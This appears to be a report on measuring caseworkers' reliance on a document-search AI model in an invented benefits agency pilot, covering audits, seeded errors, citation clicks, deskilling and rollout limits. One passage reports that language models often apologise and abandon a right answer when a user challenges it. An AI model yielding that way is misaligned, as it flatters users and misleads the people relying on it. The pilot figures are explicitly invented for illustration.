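Organisations tend to log what is easy to count. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), an interview study of companies with assistants that search documents, describes firms tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage and the problems users run into. A thumbs-up for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer, and few people give ratings. Users of Asta, a research assistant, rated fewer than 2% of its reports, according to a study of its logs, *Understanding Usage and Engagement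 in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026).

### Nine signals and their other explanations

| Signal | What it could show | What else could produce it | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The caseworker relies on the answer | The answer is right, or she copies it to correct elsewhere | A reviewer's verdict on the answer |
| Edits | She read the answer and fixed it | She changed the tone or added the client's name | A sample of edits, sorted by whether the advice changed |
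| Overrides | She caught a mistake | She rejected a right answer | A reviewer's verdict on both versions |
| Time before acceptance | She checked the answer | The phone rang | Answer length, and whether she opened a source |
| Opened citations | She checked the rule | She needed its wording for a letter | Whether she rejects answers with bad citations |
| Second checks | She had doubts | The first answer was vague | Where she looked, and whether she changed her mind |
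| Escalations | She knows when to ask for help | Office policy, or a run of hard cases | The topic and the specialist's reply |
| Errors found later | Mistakes got past her | More complaints or more inspections | A random audit |
| Self-reported trust | Her attitude to the assistant | A wish to please the managers who bought it | What she does with wrong answers |

A 120-word answer takes about half a minute to read, so a caseworker who accepts it in five seconds has not checked it. A ten-minute delay doesn't show that the caseworker did check it, because they may have been away from their desk. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes logging the average time between the system's advice and the user's decision, but one long break can distort an average. The agency should report the median time and the share of acceptances that were too fast for the caseworker to have read the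 answer.

The log should record second checks against the rulebook separately from those where the caseworker asks the assistant "Are you sure?", because only the rulebook is an independent source. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of research for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that language models often apologise and change a right answer when a user challenges it.

Signals are more useful in combination. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. Those measures could look fine if the assistant made few mistakes on the pilot's questions, because careless users would have had few wrong answers to accept.

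### Why the acceptance rate fails

Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 answers, of which 910 are right, and each accepts 910.

| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 910 of 910 | 828 of 910 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Acceptance rate | 91% | 91% |
| Reliance slope | 1 | 0 |

The first caseworker rejects every wrong answer and accepts every right one. The second accepts 91% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, as she would if she rejected one answer in eleven at random. The reliance slope, one of the measures Lee lists, distinguishes the two. It is the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers she accepts. Calculating it requires knowing which answers were wrong, which the log alone doesn't show.

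A very high acceptance rate does provide some information. If *a* is the acceptance rate and *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted must be at least

(*a* + *e* − 1) / *e*

With 9% of answers wrong, a caseworker who accepts 97% of all answers must have accepted at least two-thirds of the wrong ones. A caseworker who accepts 91% or fewer may have rejected every wrong answer. The agency also can't treat a rising acceptance rate as a warning or a success, because caseworkers may be getting careless, the assistant may be improving or the questions may be getting easier.

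One objection is that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Passi and colleagues describe a proposal to judge reliance by whether the system was likely to do better than the user, whatever the outcome. By that standard, a caseworker who is right 60% of the time should usually defer to an assistant that is right 91% of the time. This standard is fair to the caseworker, but her client still gets the wrong decision when she accepts a wrong answer, so the agency needs to count those cases too.

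### Auditing the answers that caseworkers used

The agency already has reviewers' verdicts on 400 answers. It can match these verdicts to the log and to the final letters or case notes, which show what the caseworker did after she clicked "accept". The results below are invented, like the rest of the pilot.

| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker used the answer | 22 | 318 | 340 |
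| Caseworker did not use it | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

Caseworkers used 22 of the 36 faulty answers (61%) and 318 of the 364 acceptable ones (87%), so the reliance slope is 0.26. They showed limited ability to tell good answers from bad. The interval for the 61% runs from 45% to 75%.

An audit of used answers only would find that 6.5% were faulty (22 of 340). That is a good estimate of the fault rate in what clients receive, but the agency can judge how well caseworkers filter answers only by comparing it with the 9% rate among all answers. If the two rates were equal, the filtering would not be reducing the share of faulty answers.

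When right answers are slow or expensive to establish, Lee suggests either sampling or using proxies such as disagreements and escalations. Sampling is much better, because a caseworker who unknowingly accepts a mistake won't disagree or escalate.

Errors that surface later are also a poor substitute for an audit. Clients may complain only when their payment is too low, and some mistakes emerge only at an annual review, after the pilot has ended. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns human review of work by AI agents, proposes splitting the delay before an error is fixed into the time from the action to a flag, from the flag to a review and from the review to a fix. The agency could record the same three periods for each wrong decision.

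### Seeding errors in live or shadow work

An audit relies on mistakes that occur naturally, so it may not include the rarest kinds, but the agency can insert those deliberately. Airports have long added images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and recorded how many the security officers find.

In shadow work, caseworkers draft replies to copies of recent questions, and no reply leaves the building. In live work, a few of the assistant's answers to real questions contain a planted mistake. Live seeding is closer to normal conditions, but the agency must be certain that no planted mistake reaches a client. At a minimum, it would need these safeguards:

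- **Written work only.** On the phone, a caseworker may read the answer aloud before the system can correct it.
- **An immediate correction.** The system blocks copying and sending until the caseworker has made her choice, then shows her the right answer and asks her to confirm that she has read it.
- **Excluded topics.** Seeds never appear in urgent cases, appeals or anything involving a client's safety.
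- **A same-day check.** A named member of staff confirms that each client got the right advice, and can switch off all the seeds at once.
- **A clean record.** The system removes planted answers from saved histories, and evaluators leave them out of the pilot's fault rate.

An agency that can't guarantee all five should use shadow work. Shadow work is the sensible default for benefits advice, although caseworkers may take more or less care when no client is waiting.

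In the agency's invented test, the 40 caseworkers receive 60 seeded errors in shadow work and catch 24, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. Clustering matters little because each caseworker sees only one or two seeded errors. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the interval would widen only to about 28% to 53%. If caseworkers caught real faults at the same rate, they would miss about 5,400 of the 9,000 faulty answers in every 100,000, with a range of 4,300 to 6,400 based on the first interval.

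A catch should mean that the caseworker flagged or corrected the planted mistake. Counting every unused answer as a catch would overstate how many mistakes caseworkers noticed, because they also left 13% of acceptable answers unused. At that rate, they would have left about 8 of the 60 answers with planted mistakes unused without noticing anything wrong.

The audit provides a check on the planted mistakes. Caseworkers caught 40% of them and left a similar share of the natural faults, 39%, unused. If they had caught 80% of the planted mistakes, those mistakes would probably have been too obvious.

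Seeding 60 mistakes among 2,000 answers would also raise the share of wrong answers from 9% to about 12%, which should change behaviour less than the 25% in the controlled study. But correcting caseworkers immediately reminds them that mistakes occur, so they may become less alert once live seeding stops.

The agency must also decide where to insert the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that both automatic monitors and human reviewers miss. If the agency plans to run its judge model on every answer, it should plant some errors before that step. If the judge catches 75% of those errors and caseworkers catch 40% of the rest, 15% would get through (0.25 × 0.60). The real figure could easily be higher, because the errors the judge misses may also be the hardest for people to spot.

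These results can't support scores for individual caseworkers. Someone who caught two of five seeds would have an interval of 12% to 77% for their catch rate. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport security officers, recommends aggregating results to get a large enough sample and using a large set of images that represent the items officers need to find.

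### How often people open citations

Outside the workplace, people rarely open the sources AI systems cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary above the search results. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

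The true rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page each person visited, and they collected the search pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Many of the searches were also probably too trivial to check. Surveys suggest much more clicking. In one, a quarter of ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The two figures are compatible, because someone who opens one link a month can truthfully say she clicks.

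Researchers have more reason to check, but Haddad and colleagues found that users of Asta's question-answering tool clicked through to a paper on only about 4% to 6% of reports. Users could also read a supporting excerpt without leaving the report, so the click rate understates how often they looked at evidence. They clicked through on 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. If users clicked mainly when they had doubts, the low-rated reports would probably have had the higher rate. An opened citation may indicate interest rather than suspicion.

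Click counts also depend on how the system displays its sources. *Seeing to Think* (2026) found that how a chatbot displayed its sources changed how people interacted with them while writing an essay, although people cited about the same number in every version. If the agency's supplier starts showing the text of each rule beside the answer, clicks may fall while checking increases. The agency should keep the display the same throughout the pilot or analyse each version separately.

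Citations may also affect people who never open them. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* warns that the mere presence of sources can increase trust. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a workplace pilot in which 55 employees used an assistant for a month. They liked the promise of answers with citations but often encountered wrong or untraceable citations. The agency should log every citation that fails to open, then check whether caseworkers who encounter several stop trying to open them.

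If caseworkers open the citations on 10% of answers, they cannot discover bad citations in the other 90% that way. A low opening rate is a reason to seed wrong citations and see whether anyone notices, but it does not prove that caseworkers are careless, since an experienced one may know the rule by heart.

### How checking changes over weeks of use

Some studies found that people checked less over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed possible misinformation with an AI system over four weeks. They questioned it more in the early weeks, and the share of their contributions that simply agreed with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the fourth. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), the share of people who asked the AI without watching the relevant part of the video rose by 15% to 17% over three rounds. When the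 AI began to give deceptive answers, most people did not respond to the mistakes, but the share who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones.

The trend can also go the other way. Haddad and colleagues report that users of Asta's question-answering tool opened 27% more evidence on their fourth query than on their first. In Asta's paper-finding tool, clicks on papers fell by 24% over the same period, apparently because experienced users got what they needed from the list of results. The agency could see either trend in its own log, but it could not tell from either one whether caseworkers had become more or less careful.

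*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed an academic institute three times in six months. By the last survey, 95.7% of respondents used AI daily. They remained confident that their solutions were correct, but on difficult tasks they became less confident that they could prove it. The percentages suggest that only about 23 people answered the last survey, so the finding is tentative but worth checking elsewhere.

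Averages over time can mislead when users drop out. Suppose half of the 40 caseworkers open citations on 40% of answers and the other half on 10%, for an average of 25%. If ten from the first group stop using the assistant, the average falls to 20%, although no one's checking habits have changed. Many users may drop out. First-time Asta users who encountered a system error had a 10% chance of returning, compared with 53% for those whose first query worked. The agency should follow the same caseworkers from their first week to their last, and report separately on those who stopped.

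### Whether unaided skill declines

Caseworkers who rely on the assistant for months may forget the rules they need to spot its mistakes. The best field evidence of this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of four Polish centres that compared unaided procedures in the three months before and after AI arrived. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use.

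| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unaided detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Unaided detection rate later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found growths less often after they had used AI. The Polish study counted procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, while the Norwegian study counted those in which they found any polyp of at least 5 mm.

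The Polish result is a warning, but the mix of patients may have changed over those six months. The Norwegian study found no significant loss or gain of skill. Its interval for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's result reassuring.

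The apparent improvement among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors is another example of dropout. Three of them, all with below-average detection rates at the start, performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. Once the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappears.

In short experiments, people performed worse when they lost access to AI. In a reading test in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems without it, compared with 89% for a control group. They also skipped more problems, so lower motivation may explain part of the gap. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Those who asked for help may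 have been weaker to begin with. But their results with AI also overstated how well they later did unaided, so the agency should not take good work with the assistant as evidence that caseworkers' own skills are intact.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a simple before-and-after test, though easy to run, can't separate lost skill from reduced effort, different cases or wider trends. The paper proposes giving a tool to teams in random order and comparing them as the rollout proceeds. If the agency expands, it could decide by lottery when each office gets the assistant and give every office a short unaided test on the rulebook each quarter. Scores from the offices still waiting would show how results change over time without the assistant.

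### Volunteers, novelty and privacy

The pilot log covers 40 people who may not resemble the 2,000, especially if they volunteered. A few heavy users can also dominate the totals, so the agency should calculate each signal per caseworker before averaging. It should report the first two weeks separately, because people try things with a new tool that they later stop doing. Haddad and colleagues warn that novelty probably affects what first-time users do.

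People may also check more carefully when they know they are being monitored. Nearly all the field evidence has this problem, since the Google users had agreed to install monitoring software and the Norwegian doctors knew they were in a trial. The agency can announce the monitoring and the seeded errors once, at the start, and keep logging long enough for people to return to their usual habits. It shouldn't monitor staff in secret. It should also never set targets for these signals, because a caseworker who must open 50 citations a week can do so without reading any.

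Staff need protection if the agency wants an honest record. Lee recommends aggregating and anonymising behavioural data where privacy is a concern. In the Norwegian trial, the doctors consented to the use of their data and the registry identified them only by anonymous numbers. The agency could give the log to an evaluation team outside the caseworkers' line of management, replace names with codes and publish no results for groups of fewer than ten people. In a pilot of 40, a group such as "new staff in the northern office" may contain only one person. The agency should also promise in writing not to use the log for appraisals or discipline, and take legal advice on workplace monitoring before it starts recording.

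Caseworkers' questions often contain details about a particular client, so the evaluation team cannot simply drop them, as Haddad and colleagues did with the less than 1% of research queries that appeared to include personal information. The team can instead do most of its analysis on times, clicks and verdicts, and open the text of a question only when it belongs to the audit sample.

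## Reporting the results and deciding

The agency now has figures on its reviewers, its assistant and its caseworkers. The managers deciding whether to give the assistant to 2,000 people may read only one page of those figures.

### A one-page report

The top of the page should list the decision, the model version and its settings, the edition of the rulebook and the dates of the pilot. ISED recommends that evaluators also disclose any relationship with the system's developer or deployer, and how much people checked any automatic scores. Each measure then gets one row. The totals and the breakdown into routine and complex questions are invented.

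| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Worst subgroup | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 36 of 400 (9%) | 6.6% to 12.2% | Complex: 20 of 80 (25%) | Two blind reviewers, who then settled their differences | Both may have missed the same faults |
| Reviewer agreement on faults | 0.50 (both rejected 16 answers and split on 32) | 0.36 to 0.64 | Complex: 0.44 | First verdicts, before discussion | Only two reviewers |
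| Answers with an ungrounded claim | 44 of 400 (11%) | 8.3% to 14.4% | Complex: 18 of 80 (23%) | Reviewers compared each claim with the stored passages | 16 of the 36 faulty answers were fully grounded |
| Claims that their own citations fully support | 950 of 1,200 (79%) | 76% to 82% | Complex: 200 of 320 (63%) | Reviewers opened every citation | Doesn't show whether caseworkers open them |
| Answerable questions declined | 60 of 450 (13%) | 11% to 17% | Routine: 52 of 370 (14%) | Reviewers looked up all 500 questions | Doesn't show where caseworkers went next |
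| Unanswerable questions answered | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11% to 33% | Complex: 8 of 20 (40%) | Same look-up | Only 50 questions |
| Faulty answers that caseworkers used | 22 of 36 (61%) | 45% to 75% | Complex: 13 of 20 (65%) | Evaluators matched the log to letters and case notes | Few faults, and only 40 caseworkers |

The interval for citations assumes a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer.

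The subgroup column shows a problem that isn't visible in the totals. The assistant declined a fifth of the 400 routine questions and a fifth of the 100 complex ones. It gets complex questions wrong five times as often, so it ought to decline a larger share of them. It declined 52 routine questions that it could have answered, and attempted 8 complex ones that the rulebook doesn't settle.

Evaluators should name the subgroups before they see the results, because the worst of many small groups usually looks bad. If the agency compared ten offices with 40 answers each, and the true fault rate was 9% in all of them, there would be about an even chance that at least one office had seven or more faulty answers, a rate of 17.5% or higher. Each subgroup figure also needs its own interval. For the 8 of 20 unanswerable complex questions, the interval runs from 22% to 61%.

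### Setting limits before the results arrive

The agency should write down its limits before the reviewers score anything, along with the sample size and what it will do if an interval includes the limit. Otherwise, managers who already know that the fault rate is 9% will find 10% a natural limit, when they might have justified 15% if the rate had been 12%.

The harm done by a faulty answer is the best basis for a limit on the fault rate. If a faulty answer does *c* times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, the assistant does more good than harm only while its fault rate is below 1 / (1 + *c*).

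| Harm of a faulty answer (*c*) | Highest tolerable fault rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |

The agency estimates ten minutes saved against an hour lost, so *c* is 6 and the limit is 14%. At 14% the assistant would only break even, so the agency requires the whole interval to be below the limit. It applies this rule separately to routine and complex questions. The pilot's overall interval of 6.6% to 12.2% would pass. Routine questions pass at 5% (3.1% to 8.0%), but complex questions fail at 25% (17% to 35%).

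Severe faults need a separate limit, since an average of ten-minute savings and one-hour repairs can't represent a family that wrongly loses its income.

Some limits are hard to set in advance. For instance, few organisations know what share of seeded errors a competent caseworker should catch. The agency could use the pilot's figure as a baseline and decide beforehand how large a fall would count as a failure.

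### Why one combined score hides failures

A manager might prefer one score to seven rows. Suppose the agency averages five percentages: acceptable answers (91%), fully grounded answers (89%), citation recall (79%), answerable questions answered (87%) and faulty answers that caseworkers left unused (39%). The combined score is 77.

If the supplier attached every retrieved passage to every claim, citation recall would rise to 95%, raising the combined score by 3.2 points. If the share of faulty answers left unused fell from 39% to 23% at the same time, the score would still be 77. Changing the weights would not solve this, because any average lets a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another.

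America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched in September 2026, gave a wrong health answer that could have scored perfectly on both grounding and citations. The chatbot draws only on official sources. In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a reporter asked it in three different ways about the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. It relied on the newest official page, from December, but in March a federal judge had paused the change on that page and restored the earlier recommendation.

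Separate limits can also block a good system by chance. If the system has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one. The agency can reduce this risk by letting only two results block an expansion: the fault rate and the share of faulty answers that caseworkers use. It can use the other results to find where the faults come from and what to repair.

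### How the measures affect one another

Weak reviewer agreement makes every rate that depends on the "faulty" label less certain, including selective accuracy, the judge model's recall and overreliance. The agency can see how much this matters by recalculating its main result under three ways of counting.

| Count as faulty | Routine (320 answers) | Complex (80 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers that both reviewers rejected | 8 (2.5%) | 8 (10%) |
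| The settled verdicts | 16 (5%) | 20 (25%) |
| Every answer that either reviewer rejected | 20 (6%) | 28 (35%) |

Routine questions pass even on the strictest count, where the upper end of the interval is 9.5%. Complex questions don't pass on any count, because the interval reaches 19% even on the most lenient one. The reviewers' disagreements therefore don't change the verdict on either type, although they make the fault rate for complex questions very imprecise.

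Disagreement between reviewers also affects how to read the overreliance figure, because it would be harsh to call a caseworker careless for accepting an answer that a trained reviewer also accepted. Of the 36 faulty answers, one of the two reviewers had at first accepted 20, and both had rejected the other 16. Suppose caseworkers used 14 of the 20 and 8 of the 16. They would then have used 70% of the answers with debatable faults but only 50% of those with clear faults.

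Citations can reassure people who never open them. GOV.UK Chat originally listed its sources to help its developers, but Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that test users followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and that the pages became a marker of credibility. If citations have this effect on caseworkers, better citation recall could make them check less. The agency could test this by hiding the citations from a random half of the caseworkers in its next seeded-error test.

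Abstention may have a similar effect, because an assistant that often admits it can't answer looks careful when it does answer. At present 9% of answers are faulty and caseworkers use 61% of those, or about 5.5 faulty answers for every 100 they receive. If a more cautious setting cut the fault rate to 6%, but caseworkers then trusted the remaining answers enough to use 92% of the faulty ones, they would still use about 5.5 per 100. This is a guess about behaviour, but the audit of used answers can test it.

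Overreliance also lowers the limit. A faulty answer wastes an hour on average. If caseworkers lose almost no time when they spot the fault, each faulty answer they use must waste about 100 minutes. If they became less careful and used 90% of faulty answers, the average loss would rise to 90 minutes, *c* would rise to 9 and the limit would fall from 14% to 10%.

### When the mix of questions changes

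In the pilot, 80% of questions were routine, with a 5% fault rate, and 20% were complex, with a 25% fault rate, which gives 9% overall. If half the questions from the other offices are complex, the expected rate is 15% (0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 25%), with an interval of about 10% to 20%. This interval is wider than the pilot's because half the estimate now depends on only 80 reviewed answers to complex questions.

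The agency can estimate the new mix of questions before expanding. It could collect 200 recent questions from offices outside the pilot, perhaps from emails to specialists, and have reviewers sort them by complexity. If 100 are complex, the true share is probably between 43% and 57%, so the overall fault rate would be between 13.6% and 16.4%, before allowing for uncertainty in the two fault rates. Emails to specialists will contain too many complex questions, so the agency should also record the questions that come up on a few ordinary days.

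New offices may also have local rules that the assistant has never had to search, which could change the two fault rates. The only way to find out is to review answers from those offices.

### Full expansion, routine questions only, or a hold

The table compares one year under each option. It assumes that each of the 2,000 caseworkers receives one answer a week and that half of the answers are to complex questions. Under the hold option, the 40 pilot users keep their current mix of questions. Net value is the number of acceptable answers minus six times the number of faulty ones.

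| | Full expansion | Routine questions only | Hold at 40 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 85,000 | 47,500 | 1,820 |
| Faulty answers | 15,000 | 2,500 | 180 |
| Faulty answers that caseworkers use | 9,500 | 1,400 | 110 |
| Net value | −5,000 | 32,500 | 740 |

The agency should expand the assistant for routine questions only. At ten minutes per unit, that expansion would have a net value of about 5,400 hours a year, while full expansion would lose about 830. Complex questions would also account for 85% of the faulty answers that caseworkers use.

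This verdict depends on *c*, but a small change in *c* would not reverse it. Complex answers are worth releasing only if *c* is below 3. Even if their true fault rate were 17%, the bottom of the interval, *c* would have to be below about 5, and mistakes on complex cases probably do more harm than average.

The agency's controlled study provides a serious argument for full expansion. Caseworkers' accuracy rose from 62% to 78% with the assistant, even though 25% of its advice was wrong, the same as the fault rate on complex questions. If caseworkers would otherwise guess, withholding the assistant leaves many clients with worse decisions. But caseworkers in the study had to decide alone, whereas in the office they can send a hard question to a specialist. The agency should check how caseworkers settled 50 recent complex questions. If most had no specialist to ask, the case for giving them the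 assistant with a mandatory second check is much stronger.

Holding off on expansion is the safer choice if the agency doubts its evidence. It has reason to, because the 40 users may be unusual and the reviewers agreed poorly. But the routine result still stands under the strictest count of faults, and waiting would give up most of the time the assistant could save. A staged rollout addresses the doubt about users better than a longer pilot with the same 40 people.

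To expand to routine questions only, the agency needs a way to separate them from complex ones. GOV.UK Chat already uses a language model to sort incoming questions, but by the user's intention rather than by difficulty. Suppose the agency's sorter lets through 10% of complex questions and wrongly blocks 5% of routine ones. The fault rate on released answers would be 6.9%, and the net value would fall to about 27,000. If the sorter let through 30% of complex questions, the fault rate would be nearly 10%. The agency should test the sorter on labelled questions before launch, and also use a topic filter to block questions about appeals.

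The first stage could cover 200 randomly chosen caseworkers, including new staff, for three months. The Australian Taxation Office is also introducing an AI search feature gradually. According to iTnews' *ATO to trial AI smart search in two phases*, the office is testing the feature on a separate trial website and will pause for about three weeks before a second phase on its main site, where users can still switch to the old search.

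The agency should also decide in advance what would make it stop.

1. **Too many faults.** Each month, reviewers score 200 random answers, and the agency pauses the rollout if 20 or more are faulty. If the true rate is still 5%, this would happen by chance in about 0.3% of months. If the rate has risen to 14%, one month's sample would reveal it about 96% of the time.
2. **A severe fault.** If a wrong answer costs a client a benefit, the agency switches off that topic until it knows the cause.
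3. **Less careful users.** Caseworkers caught 24 of 60 seeded errors in the pilot. The agency pauses if they catch 15 or fewer in a later test of the same size, which would happen only about 1% of the time if their true catch rate were still 40%.
4. **A changed system.** After a new model or a major rule change, the assistant stays off until it passes the fixed set of test questions again.

Complex questions stay with the 40 pilot users, and a specialist checks each answer before anyone acts on it. Those checks also provide the labelled answers the agency needs to reconsider this restriction.

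### GOV.UK Chat, a real expansion

The Government Digital Service faced a similar decision about GOV.UK Chat, although its users are members of the public. It used six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. These cover most of the system's behavior, but none covers what people do with a wrong answer.

The team expanded the chatbot gradually. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, followed by a test with a dozen users and a pilot to which the team invited 1,000 people. The team decided its next step after each phase and concluded from the 2023 pilot that answers were not yet accurate enough for a government website. In a later web pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and the team scored 1,084 question-answer pairs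 by hand. In the most recent pilot, 641 people used the chatbot in the GOV.UK app for four weeks, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If both figures describe the same questions, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. The invented agency's figure is close, at 81% of answerable questions (364 of 450), though the two teams define a good answer differently.

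The Government Digital Service's account gives no confidence interval. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 answers in the app pilot, the sample was large enough, with a sampling error of less than two points either way. The starting accuracy is less clear. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces a written answer in which the minister Lord Vallance put accuracy at 80% in the November 2023 test. The 76% may come from a different test or a stricter standard, so the improvement could be 10 points or 14.

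Assessors apply a strict test, rating an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. The rating can still miss problems. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, the consumer group Which? describes asking the chatbot whether someone earning £12,570 a year starts paying tax. It correctly said no, but Which? thought the answer could mislead because tax starts with the next penny earned.

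The published accounts of the pilots give no figure for reviewer agreement. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that tax specialists scored answers. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record from DSIT, the department responsible for the tool, describes judge models that rated factual precision, recall, relevance and groundedness. Neither reports how often two specialists agreed, or how often the judge models agreed with the specialists, though the team may have measured both. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a minister who told Parliament that the chatbot undergoes "independent evaluation".

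They also don't give a rate of overreliance. The closest evidence is about what users believed. Some thought answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others were confident they would spot any mistake. After the team redesigned its warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate. This was much higher than before, but the team had also changed the question, which may explain part of the rise.

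Users can understand that a chatbot may be wrong without checking its answers, and the safeguards depend on checking. The official record's entry for human review states only that users can see the source pages and that the tool encourages them to check. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) adds that the team condensed the web version's three introductory messages into one for the app, so the 80% may not apply to the version people now use.

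The chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, and that performance matched the pilot's. At 90% accuracy, up to about 1,500 of the answers would have been inaccurate, though many of those would only have been incomplete.

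The launch was reasonable on this evidence. The chatbot makes no decisions about anyone, its users can still search the website, and the quiet first weeks gave the team a chance to withdraw it. But the published figures don't show how many people act on a wrong answer, or whether accuracy is lower for benefits than for driving licences. A seeded-error test with volunteers and a table of accuracy by topic would show both fairly cheaply.

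### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets the most explicit legal duty on oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the article lists five things an overseer must be able to do, beginning with understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring its operation. The organisation that uses the system must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

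These duties don't apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the current dates after an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the sector laws in Annex I. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which the law firm Kennedys wrote while the amendment was still a proposal, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030. An authority should take legal advice before relying on that later date. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public benefits, but it is debatable whether an assistant that only explains rules to caseworkers is one of them.

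The Act also requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, its term for overreliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The criticism is persuasive, because an on-screen warning could satisfy a duty to raise awareness while caseworkers with 40 seconds per question continue to accept whatever appears. A measured catch rate would be much better evidence that oversight works.

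In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) dates it to 3 April 2025. An agency must have a plan to discontinue such a system when it performs badly, and must stop using it if it can't reduce the risks properly. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists further practices, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring with periodic human review, and training and assessment for the people who use the output.

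The tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. On a sensible reading, an agency that expects half its questions to be complex can't rely on a test in which only a fifth are complex. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance, and they must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

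ISED's guidance for evaluators is more specific about statistics. It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation, and human spot checks wherever a judge model does the scoring. ISED wrote the guidance as a member of the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international network of government evaluators. It describes its proposals as consistent with NIST-800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and points to a report template from the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation.

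None of these documents sets a maximum fault rate or an acceptable level of overreliance. That is probably right, because the tolerable rate depends on how serious an error would be, but an organisation that complies with them still has to choose its own limits.

### When five measures are too many

Collecting all this evidence takes over 200 hours, not including checking citations or writing the report. At five minutes an answer, two reviewers need a total of 67 hours to review the agency's 400 answers. The grounding check takes another 80 hours, and a two-hour study with 30 caseworkers takes 60.

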